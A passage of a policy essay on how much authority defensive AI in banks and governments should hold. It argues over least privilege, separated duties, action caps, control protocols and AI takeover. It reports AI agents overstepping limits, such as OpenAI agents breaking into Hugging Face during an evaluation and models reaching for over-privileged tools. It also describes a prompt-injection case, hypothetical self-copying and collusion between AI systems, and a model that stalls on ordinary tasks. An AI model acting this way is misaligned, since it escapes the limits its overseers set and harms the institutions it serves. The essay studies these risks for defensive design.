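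The evidence supports Wyden's view that wiretap systems attract intruders, but not the idea that these systems let the intruders in. A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were one of several targets and not always the point of entry. Nextgov reported that the intruders at two companies had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system. They could probably have stolen call records even if the wiretap systems had never been built.

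An administrator's account at one company had access to more than 100,000 routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network, according to Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House. Cybersecurity Dive quoted her as saying that intruders gained the same access when they took over the account. A narrower design would have given each administrator access to only one part of the network. Neuberger wanted companies to divide their networks this way so that an intruder who got into one part would be contained there, according to The Record.

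It is unclear how much this would have prevented. CyberScoop reported that an FBI official blamed basic weaknesses rather than sophisticated tools, which suggests that ordinary precautions would have helped. But as of January 2025 the government had not disclosed the intruders' methods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). In August 2026 a House committee pointed to another possible route when it found that phone companies had connected their networks to data centers and equipment with possible links to Chinese telecom firms barred from operating in the United States, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Giving administrator accounts less access would not have closed that route, though it might have limited what the intruders could reach through it.

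### CrowdStrike: an update sent to everyone

The third case involved a faulty update rather than an intruder. Companies install CrowdStrike's Falcon software on their computers to detect attacks, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new instructions about what to look for. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A fault in the file made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than eight million machines, Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted airlines and hospitals, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

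Two kinds of access made the fault so damaging. Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program's error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike could also send a file to all its customers at once. *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unsigned engineering account, says that these detection updates did not go to a small test group first, and that technicians had to repair crashed machines by hand because those machines could not receive the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Falcon installations of the affected type were online again ten days later.

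A staged release would probably have limited the damage to the first group of computers. CrowdStrike has since added further deployment stages and checks, described in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). However, the last computers to receive an update now go without its protection for longer, and a defender racing an attack may not want to wait. Running less of the software in the kernel would also have helped, though it might have made the software less able to detect or stop an attack.

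This may be the closest of the three cases to an ordinary failure of defensive AI. Even without a hostile goal, a system that can change fraud rules at every bank in a country could lock millions of people out of their accounts within minutes by making one bad rule.

### From human misuse to AI takeover

In all three cases, the harm grew with the extent of access, whether the cause was a spy, a thief or a programming error. People who favor narrow authority can therefore argue for limiting access without predicting who will cause the next incident. A misaligned AI would be one more possible cause, so the same limits should reduce the damage it could do. This is a reasonable argument that narrow authority would limit the damage from an incident, but a much weaker argument that it would prevent an AI takeover.

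The system itself did not choose a harmful goal in any of these cases. Spies used the Greek exchanges and the American networks, and CrowdStrike's engineers made a mistake. An argument about AI takeover must also show that a defensive AI might use its access against the people who gave it, and there is now some evidence for this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that agents can go well beyond their assigned scope, though it was far from an attempt to control an institution. It also complicates the case for narrow authority, because the agents got past limits that were supposed to contain them.

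None of the three cases ended in a takeover. The Greek government stayed in office, the phone companies kept control of their networks, and the crashed computers started again. Someone who listened to a prime minister's calls for months may have gained influence, but nobody has shown that they used it to seize power. The cases were also chosen because they were failures. For decades, police in many countries have used wiretaps and security companies have sent updates to millions of computers, mostly without a disaster on this scale. Estimating how likely such harm is would require a count of the systems that had similar access and did no serious harm.

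AI could also make the past a poor guide in the other direction. The intruders in Athens had to hide, and a clumsy update exposed them. A misaligned model already working inside a bank would have a legitimate reason to be there, and might understand the bank's defenses better than its staff do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The controls don't address agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while "functioning exactly as engineered", the danger at the center of Christiano's story. Narrow permissions might still slow such a model down, but past cases of spies and software faults are not a good test of whether they would.

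The difference affects how much crime is worth accepting in return for a limit. A government that believes a limit prevents a takeover can justify accepting much more fraud, since losing control of its institutions would be far worse. A limit that mainly prevents outages and break-ins is justified only if they would do more harm than the crime it lets through. The three cases give good reasons for limits of this second kind, but much less support for blocking every fast automated freeze because of what a future AI might do.

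## The case that permission limits are the wrong remedy

Supporters of fast authority and supporters of narrow authority both expect institutions to build powerful defensive AI, but disagree about its permissions. Some critics think permissions are the wrong thing to argue about. Many of them would rather make crime so difficult that nobody needs a powerful defender. Others doubt that permissions could bind an AI far more capable than people, and want developers to make such an AI trustworthy or withhold it.

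### Armor for everyone

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, provided they don't give more power to a central authority. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He adds the condition about central authority because where attacking is easier than defending, people live under constant threat, and someone can offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently.

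Buterin wrote that defenses should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, in a passage that Kokotajlo (2025) discussed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. A national system that freezes suspects' accounts is an example of hunting wolves, and Buterin warns that a powerful AI could subvert such a system and use it to attack. A phone program that warns its owner about a cloned voice is an example of armor. Someone who took control of the program could deceive the owner but could not freeze anyone's account. Buterin wants this kind of AI to run on people's own devices and be loyal to them. This arrangement would give less protection if every device automatically installed the same update from one company, as CrowdStrike customers' devices did. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), a conversation with Sophia Dew and Binji Pande, Buterin discussed "sanctuary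 technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

To give equipment owners a reason to pay for security, Buterin suggests making them liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This requires courts but no central defender. It would do less for owners who can't afford security, and a hospital in that position would have even less money for it after paying damages.

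The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend a similar remedy. They made resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, their main answer to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and updated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* When worms began spreading across the internet, the successful response was to pay people to report flaws, test software automatically and get better at installing fixes, rather than to restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

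Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting which models companies may release, and do not discuss the permissions of a bank's AI. But their objection that a defense relying on a single chokepoint is brittle, and that the damage is greater when it breaks, also applies to a central defender. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks, which seem to include fraud.

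Some of the least expensive defenses are simple procedures. In a callback, a person who receives payment instructions phones the supposed sender on a number they already had. If the Arup employee had left the video meeting and called the chief financial officer this way, the fraud would probably have failed. A cooling-off rule delays everyone's first payment to a new recipient, perhaps by a day. Because the rule applies to everyone, no machine has to decide who looks like a criminal, and an official cannot easily use it against an opponent. However, it also delays legitimate payments, such as those for house purchases. Neither procedure is likely to do much about investment scams, which made up most of the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI. Someone who has trusted a scammer for weeks may see no reason to call anyone else, and may still want to pay the next day.

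### The people criminals are robbing now

The best objection to relying on hardening targets is that it takes years, and criminals are robbing people now. The blog essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that cybersecurity is "probably defense-dominated", partly because AI makes code so cheap that companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features. But many hospitals and city halls cannot afford a full-time security team to install the fixes, and people will still fall for a convincing message. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They also note that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

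Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over the world, thinks protecting every potential victim is sometimes not an option. Kokotajlo gives the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. In the same discussion, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether defenders prepare in time even when they could. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

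Buterin replies in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that forecasters should not assume that only one side's technology will improve. He agrees that many of the proposed defenses look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But he argues that the world *AI 2027* describes, which could cure cancer and aging by 2029, could also deploy much better defenses. This is a fair answer to the scenario, but it does not help someone who loses their savings to AI-enabled crime this year.

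For now, the better reply is that some hardening is quick. The South Korean institutions that lost data to ARTEX users lacked a second login step, and adding one does not take years. Each weakness an institution fixes leaves less for a defensive AI to do, so the AI needs less power. Still, AISI's hardened test network was compromised in every completed run, so hardening may not be enough without monitoring. Buterin's approach could therefore reduce the need for fast automated defenses without removing it, at least for now.

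### An AI that could get around its permissions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that stronger defenses or permission limits would stop the kind of AI he fears most. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI, which learns more as a human brain does, will replace today's large language models as the main danger. This AI could go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, perhaps in a single training run. Byrnes guesses that training one to human level might take only one gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups could do it.

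Byrnes's argument depends on "free energy", AI safety researchers' term for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or closed off. Examples are computer chips that nobody has hacked or secured, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. The amount of free energy depends on who is looking for it. A bank may offer no opportunities to a human thief but many to a superintelligent AI. Weaker AI systems could close off some opportunities in advance. But Byrnes expects at least one jump in ability to be so large that the new AI finds far more opportunities than anyone has closed off, and can overpower or outbid everything that came before it.

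If that is right, permission lists have a serious weakness, because the people who write them can only block the routes they know about. A fraud system without permission to freeze accounts might persuade an employee to freeze them, or find a flaw in the software that checks its permissions. Byrnes also thinks society would have little chance to prepare. If word got out about how the new AI works, many groups would race to build it, and if its developers kept it secret, nobody else could strengthen their defenses against it.

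Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how to give such an AI good motives before it exists. *The Problem*, by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. *Keep The Future Human* argues that people will not be able to control superintelligence. On these views, having a superintelligent fraud system would be a bigger mistake for a bank than giving it the wrong permissions.

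The argument is much weaker when applied to the systems that banks use today. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, Byrnes said that language models would be unable to wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. Byrnes was less sure what a takeover would require, and spoke before language models could take control of AISI's hardened network unaided. Even so, someone who accepts Byrnes's whole argument could favor strict permissions for today's fraud systems.

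### Decisions that people cannot judge

A human check might fail even if the AI never gets around it. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that AI systems may become so capable that people can no longer tell which ones are misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave people in charge. This could happen because the AI knows things nobody else can check, or because a long argument contains an error no reader can find. A rested expert would fail too, so the problem differs from approval fatigue, in which tired reviewers approve everything. It is closer to Christiano's story, in which people can judge only by results.

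Suppose a defensive AI asks two officials to freeze 4,000 accounts it has linked to a planned attack. If the evidence is a pattern across millions of payments, the officials can trust the system or refuse, but they cannot properly check it. Tom Davidson replied to Finnveden that some evidence of misbehavior would be easy to understand, such as an AI trying to copy itself off its developer's computers, or hiding an answer that experiments show it knew. A misaligned AI would have to avoid plans that leave such evidence, which would narrow its options. The officials could also insist on requests small enough to check, though they might then be too slow to stop a real attack.

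### Using one AI to check another

If people cannot judge a powerful AI, a rival AI might be able to. Kokotajlo agrees that a well-prepared and trustworthy rival could defeat any particular method of attack, but expects power to be too concentrated by then. He fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would set its developer back by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lag might be acceptable, because building the physical means for a takeover could take years.

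They also disagree about whether rival systems would stay rivals. Finnveden worries that several misaligned systems might join forces against people and divide the gains. Davidson asks why one of them would not inform on the others instead. People can offer it a reward and use courts and contracts to make the promise credible, while an AI planning to break the law is a poor partner for another AI. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough. Buying its fraud and auditing systems from different developers therefore probably helps a bank, but the two systems might still cooperate against it.

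Defenders also have to obey the law, as Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. An attacking AI can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto hacked servers. An AI run by the police could act only after someone had broken a law, and only within its own territory. Barten and Martin note that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves become a threat. They think overlapping defenses are the most promising approach, but warn that these defenses could all fail if an attacker wins in one area where winning is enough for a takeover, such as biological weapons. They rate cybersecurity as moderately favoring attackers, which conflicts with the more hopeful view in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* They call their ratings speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

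### What an imperfect limit can still do

The best objection to the case against limits is that a limit can be useful even if an AI can break it. It may delay an attempt, make it visible or reduce what it can achieve. Barten and Martin imagine a logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into connected systems. Separate monitors detect the unusual network traffic and extra use of computing power, and people disconnect the AI. Restricting the AI's access would make such an attempt easier to notice, because the AI would have to break into a system instead of using a connection it already had.

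Withholding access from an AI system is a stronger protection than telling the system not to use that access. If nobody connects a fraud model to the police dispatch system, the model cannot send officers, even if it misbehaves, unless it first gains access itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show that AI agents can sometimes do this, so withholding access makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

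Obstacles may matter most for AI systems that are dangerous but not yet overwhelming. Barten and Martin think that a misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it might try to take over early, even with poor odds. A limit that exposed such an attempt would also warn people about later systems. In a comment on their post, Seth Herd estimated that defenses like theirs would improve safety for months to years but would not hold against a true superintelligence. Byrnes's side can reply that limits also give people false confidence. An institution that would never deploy an untrustworthy AI with full access might deploy it with a permission list, and then expand the list.

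One problem with holding AI back is that someone needs the power to enforce it. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse. Byrnes doubts that governments could enforce a pause if a few ordinary chips were enough. Buterin has sketched a design, in case liability proves too weak, in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the signers could not shut down just one company. They could still threaten to shut down everyone, which would give them considerable power.

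### The facts in dispute

People on all sides could change their minds about limits if they knew the answers to five factual questions.

- Do narrow permissions hold? Supporters of least privilege expect most agents to stay within the access they have, while Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to find a way around it. It would help to know how often today's agents exceed their permissions, and how soon anyone notices.
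- Do human checks work? The case for fast authority assumes that reviewers add little accuracy, and Forethought's proposals assume that some officials will refuse an unlawful order. If Finnveden is right, even careful reviewers will eventually be unable to judge what they approve.
- Can people undo a defensive action in time? An instant freeze is much easier to defend if the bank can restore a wrongly frozen customer before the rent is due. It is harder to defend if the customer has to appeal to the same system that made the mistake.
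- Do powers expire? Temporary authority is a reasonable compromise if governments let it lapse once the danger passes. Buterin's worry about protectors who never leave is a worry that they won't.
- Does decentralized detection catch enough crime? Buterin's approach depends on it, and supporters of broad access to data think that separate defenders miss too much. If the difference is small, a central system is hard to justify. A large difference would mean more victims for every year that a country goes without one.

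## Whether least privilege holds for defensive AI

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, which limits the damage that an accident, mistake or attack can do. They also distinguished permission to read from permission to write, and used "principal" for anyone or anything that receives access and can be held accountable for using it.

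Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does the same thing every day, because an engineer can list the permissions it needs. An AI agent investigating a mule account might read payment records in the morning and need to stop a transfer in the afternoon. If its permanent permissions cover everything it might do, it will have more access than it needs for almost every task it performs.

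### Applying the principle to an agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent to investigate alerts and hold suspicious payments. The bank first gives the agent its own identity. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with a named human owner and a written purpose. If several agents share a password, nobody can tell which of them acted, and shutting one out takes longer.

The bank then gives the agent one role for reading records and another for placing holds. Microsoft would also require extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data. Every system the agent contacts should recheck the agent's permissions, in case an earlier check was wrong.

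Next, the bank computes permissions for each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes one way to do this. When someone assigns a task, the bank's software creates a token that records which agent is acting, for whom and for what purpose. The agent's software exchanges the token for credentials that allow one kind of action on one resource. These credentials expire quickly, so they are less useful to a thief.

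Permissions that aren't tied to the task can be too broad even when each one looks reasonable. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

The bank also caps how many holds the agent can place and how much money they can cover. It prevents the agent from changing any of these limits, as the six cyber agencies also advise. This is easy to get wrong. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents that run on their users' own machines. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages,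 so an attacker who takes over the message-processing code may be able to switch off the file access controls. Some agents of this type can also rewrite their own code. The four agents are general-purpose assistants, and a bank would presumably build something stricter. Pirch and colleagues think that well-known techniques from operating systems would fix many of the weaknesses.

### The wrong permission at the US Treasury

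An organization can follow these steps and still grant the wrong permission by accident. The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles about 88 percent of the federal government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. In January 2025 the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative, formed a two-person team at the Treasury, partly to find ways to reduce payment fraud. The team's engineer, Marko Elez, asked for access to the bureau's payment systems.

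The bureau anticipated the danger and planned precautions, which Joseph Gioeli, one of its deputy commissioners, described under oath in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025). Elez could connect only through a laptop that the bureau monitored. He could edit copies of the source code, but only in an isolated environment from which he could not change the real systems. He was to have read-only access to the payment databases.

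On February 5, staff connected Elez to the Secure Payment System database, which agencies use to certify payments. The next morning they discovered that they had given him permission to write to it as well as read it. They corrected the setting and began a forensic investigation. According to Gioeli, Elez had used the database only once, in a supervised session, and had changed nothing. Elez resigned the day staff discovered the error, and as far as the bureau knew, he never learned that he had the extra permission.

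Gioeli gave evidence for the side that had made the mistake, before the bureau had finished reviewing its logs. The judge, Vargas (2025), also found in *Opinion and Order* that the bureau had granted the write permission in error, but was less sure about the other safeguards. For example, the government had told the court that it could block USB drives on the laptop, but not whether it had done so. Vargas barred the DOGE team from the payment records, mainly because of the risk to confidential data. According to Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity at Treasury*, *Wired* had earlier reported that Elez had write access to two sensitive systems and many administrator-level privileges. The sworn account supports write access to only one database, for less than a day.

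The mistake did no known harm, partly because Elez apparently did not know about it. An AI agent in his position might have found the extra permission within seconds, since agents often try one tool after another until something works. A bank could catch such errors by testing each new account before the agent uses it, for instance by attempting a write that should fail.

### What agents do with more power than they need

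Some permissions will always be broader than a task requires, so it matters whether agents avoid using the excess. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, health care and government. Each task came with six tools that could each complete it, three of them ordinary and three more powerful than the task required. For example, a model could change an employee's manager by submitting the usual personnel form or by writing directly to the company's database. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error the first time a model tried them.

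In more than 30 percent of their tasks, six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 65 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. The models used powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but used one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. This is a bad pattern for a defensive system because computers are most likely to return errors during an attack, so the agent would use its broadest powers when staff are busiest.

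General safety training did not stop models from overusing powerful tools. When Yang and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behavior fell from 42 to 7 percent, but its overuse of powerful tools rose from 50 to 61 percent. Training aimed at the choice of tools worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of overuse to 27 percent.

It might be easier to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not help, so the models were responding to the information about privilege. But several models mostly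 postponed using the powerful tool until each ordinary one had failed once.

Combining the labels with a written instruction to prefer low privileges had a larger effect. One big open model then finished 51 percent of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19 percent with neither the labels nor the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again. Without extra help, it finished only 20 percent of tasks. A fraud agent that behaved this way would be safe to deploy but would let many thefts through.

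Both experiments were simulations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models. The experiments also measured which permitted tools the models chose, not whether the models would break into a system without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The results still show that a bank should not give an agent a power it doesn't need and trust the agent not to use it.

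### Permissions computed for each task

Choosing permissions by hand for every task an agent receives takes too much time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small AI model could do it. The test used 600 written tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk, so database access counted three times as much as the least risky permission.

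Noyan's system has three layers. A fixed list for each department sets the most permissions its agents can have. A small language model then reads the task and predicts which permissions the task requires. Last, a few rules remove dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites, unless the department has a legitimate reason to combine them.

The department lists, which assign access by job as most companies do for their employees, removed 28 percent of the weighted risk compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. Adding the language model raised the reduction to 84 percent. The model is small enough to run on a company's own computers.

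The 84 percent figure overstates the system's performance, however, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100 percent. In the test of the combined system, 23 of 100 tasks lost at least one permission they required. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should cause such failures in fewer than 10 percent of tasks while being precise about what it granted, and no version met both conditions. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, to predict the permissions reduced the failures to 11 percent of tasks. But it gave 42 percent of tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with 23 percent for the small model at the same settings.

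A failure rate of one task in five could be expensive for a bank. If the agent needed to place a hold and the system withheld that power, the thief would probably get the money unless a person stepped in. The rate might be lower in practice, because fraud alerts vary less than the work of six departments.

Noyan tested only honest tasks, which is a more serious gap. An attacker who can influence a task's description may be able to make the language model grant too much. The rules about dangerous pairs would still apply, since they don't depend on the description, but they offer little protection by themselves. Without the language model, they removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the remaining risk in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks in the departments where they had any effect. Noyan suggests applying these rules while the agent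 works and blocking it only when it tries to use both halves of a pair, but has not yet tested this.

### A budget for extra authority

An agent could also start with very little authority and borrow more as it works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes such a scheme. The owner decides which extra permissions the agent may borrow, each for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills, and when the budget runs out, the system takes back everything the agent has borrowed. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden no matter how much of the budget is left.

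The cost per minute is:

cost = s × (sum of h × w over everything borrowed)

Here w is the power of each permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, that combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change something or send data outside. The factor s is 1.5 for an agent with one of these and 3 for an agent with two, and the system refuses the third. An agent that has read untrusted text and borrows both read and write access to some public code has two of the three, so it uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

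Parkinson and colleagues ran a short simulation of an attack on a coding assistant. A malicious comment on a public project contained instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The system blocked the assistant from publishing anything. Before the budget ran out, the assistant gained access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each. Its requests for 22 more reached the owner as a single question, which would look suspicious because the assistant was only supposed to be summarizing comments. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation is not evidence that it works in practice. The experiment with labels tested one part of the idea, whether models respond to information about privilege, but did not enforce a budget.

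The scheme guarantees that the total authority an agent borrows over any period, measured as power multiplied by time, cannot exceed its starting budget plus any refills and anything the owner has added. This assumes that the agent has no access outside the scheme and that the system can take permissions back promptly. The guarantee limits how long an agent holds a power, but not how much harm it does in that time. An agent that can place 50 account holds a second could place 18,000 in six minutes of write access.

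Defensive AI may also need the forbidden combination. A bank's anti-fraud agent might read messages from strangers, look up private account records and stop payments, which together make up the combination. The bank would have to either approve exceptions one at a time or have one agent read the messages and pass a checked summary to another agent that never sees the messages.

### Power through approvals and combinations

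An agent's own permissions may not reveal how much power it has. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two reasons. One is gatekeeping, where an agent cannot open customer accounts but can approve access for someone who will. A review of that agent's data access would find nothing alarming. The other is composition, where permissions that are harmless separately become dangerous together. For example, one bank agent might write risk reports while another reads them and freezes accounts. The first agent cannot freeze an account itself, but it could get one frozen by writing a false report.

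Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence each other. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel then measures how far apart the resources they control are within the organization:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organization at level 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. For two sensitive resources in the same small finance team, at level 3, the distance is 1.75/128, or about 0.014. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, and the smallest unit containing both is a division at level 1, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22.

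The organization chooses a threshold distance, and influence between agents at least that far apart requires explicit permission. A second limit caps the range of powers that any one agent can reach, directly or through others. Parisel also looks for agents that could work together to get around the rules. An agent might approve another's access and also influence how the other uses it, or an agent seeking access might influence the one that approves it. A chain of influence might also connect parts of the organization that are supposed to stay separate.

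Parisel's method is theoretical, and its example is an invented company. It identifies what agents could do rather than what they have done. A large bank might therefore get so many warnings that its staff stop reading them. The distance measure also leaves out how harmful an action is. The distance between reading an account and freezing it is zero because both involve the same account, so a bank using the method would still need a separate limit on freezing.

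### A cap on account holds

A cap on the number of actions is a cruder limit, but it doesn't depend on predicting what a task needs or how agents might combine. Suppose a bank's agent can place 50 account holds a second, and a bad update makes it hold accounts at random. If staff notice after 30 minutes, the agent will have placed 50 × 1,800 = 90,000 holds. With a cap of 500 an hour, spread evenly, it will have placed 250. Without the cap, staff would have to stop the agent within five seconds to limit it to 250 holds.

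If the bank caps the agent at 500 holds per clock hour, the agent could place all 500 in the first ten seconds and another 500 as soon as the next hour begins. The cap must cover all copies of the agent together, or ten copies could place 5,000 holds an hour. The bank should build the cap into the payment system, where the agent cannot edit it.

Now suppose a real attack requires the bank to place 2,000 holds in an hour. The agent places 500, and the other 1,500 wait for a person to lift the cap. If each account has $2,000 at risk, the bank has left $3 million exposed, and thieves may need only minutes to move it. Spreading the holds evenly over the hour makes this worse, since the agent can place only about 83 in the first ten minutes.

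The bank could reduce this drawback by setting different caps for different actions, allowing many more short payment delays than account freezes. It could also have the agent deal with the largest payments first. Criminals would probably respond by making large decoy payments to use up the cap before they moved the rest of the money. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their scheme, where a hijacked agent could use up its whole budget and leave none for legitimate work.

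Caps are much less useful against abuse that is slow or precisely aimed. An agent that stayed just under this cap could still place 12,000 holds a day, and it would need only one to freeze an opposition party's account the week before an election. To prevent that, a bank could require someone else's approval before the agent acts on certain accounts, however few holds it has placed.

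## Whether separated duties and human-held keys are real checks

Banks have long required two people to make a large payment. One employee prepares it, and a colleague who cannot create or edit payments checks it against the paperwork and releases it. A clerk then needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and the colleague may catch typing errors. The same arrangement could stop a defensive AI from freezing an account on its own authority, but only if the approver actually evaluates the request.

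### Clark and Wilson's rules

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned this practice into rules for computers. They argued that businesses cared more about preventing anyone from falsifying their accounts than about controlling who could read secrets, which was then the main concern of military computer security.

One of Clark and Wilson's examples is a purchase, in which someone authorizes the order, someone records that the goods arrived, someone records the invoice, and someone authorizes the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented company for goods that never existed. If a different person does each step, the same fraud requires a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson also suggested assigning people to the steps at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

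Under their model, people change important records only through approved programs, and the computer keeps a list of who may run which program on which records. Other programs check that the books still balance. Anyone who approves a program or edits the list may not run that program. This last rule matters most for defensive AI, because an agent that places holds and also edits the list of what it may do can approve its own actions.

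Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it separated duties sensibly even though it broke Clark and Wilson's rules. The product divided authorizing officers into two groups. Each day a manager chose one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed authorization from an officer in each. But the product's documentation suggested that in a small company the manager could also be an officer, which would remove part of the check. A small bank with one fraud specialist on duty would also be tempted to combine roles.

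### Separate roles for AI agents

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) splits an AI system's work among a planner that proposes actions, a gate that approves or refuses them, an executor that carries them out, and an auditor that reviews the log. The planner cannot change the gate, its rules or the log.

In a bank, the planner might propose holding a $12,000 payment for 24 hours. It would submit a form with fixed fields for the action, account, amount and duration, so the gate would not have to interpret free text. The gate checks the form against its rules, then allows the hold, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person does not respond, the request fails.

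An approval is valid only for the exact action that the gate examined. The gate computes a hash of the request, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Before acting, the executor recomputes the hash and rejects the request if the two codes differ, as they would if someone had changed the duration from 24 hours to 30 days. The executor also records each approval as used, so that one approval cannot authorize a second hold.

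In Jing's September 2026 benchmark, the full design cut the attack success rate from 98.3 to 7.7 percent but refused 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks.

Amazon researchers have built similar rules into a program for running agents, described in *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). Whoever writes an action may not authorize it, and an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. When one model proposes a risky action, another model with no tools judges it. When a person approves certain files, the approval covers only the text they read, and any later edit cancels it.

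Eisenach and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked proof that, under the default settings, anything with irreversible effects is reviewed unless another limit confines those effects. This is a stronger assurance than most software has. But the proof guarantees only that a review takes place, so it would still hold if the reviewer approved everything.

### Agents that approve one another

Jing quotes the risk company Kovrr's warning that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, whereas "Agents can, by routing through each other." Suppose a fraud agent asks a compliance agent to approve a freeze, and the compliance agent relies only on the fraud agent's report. The log will record two approvals, but only one agent will have looked at the evidence.

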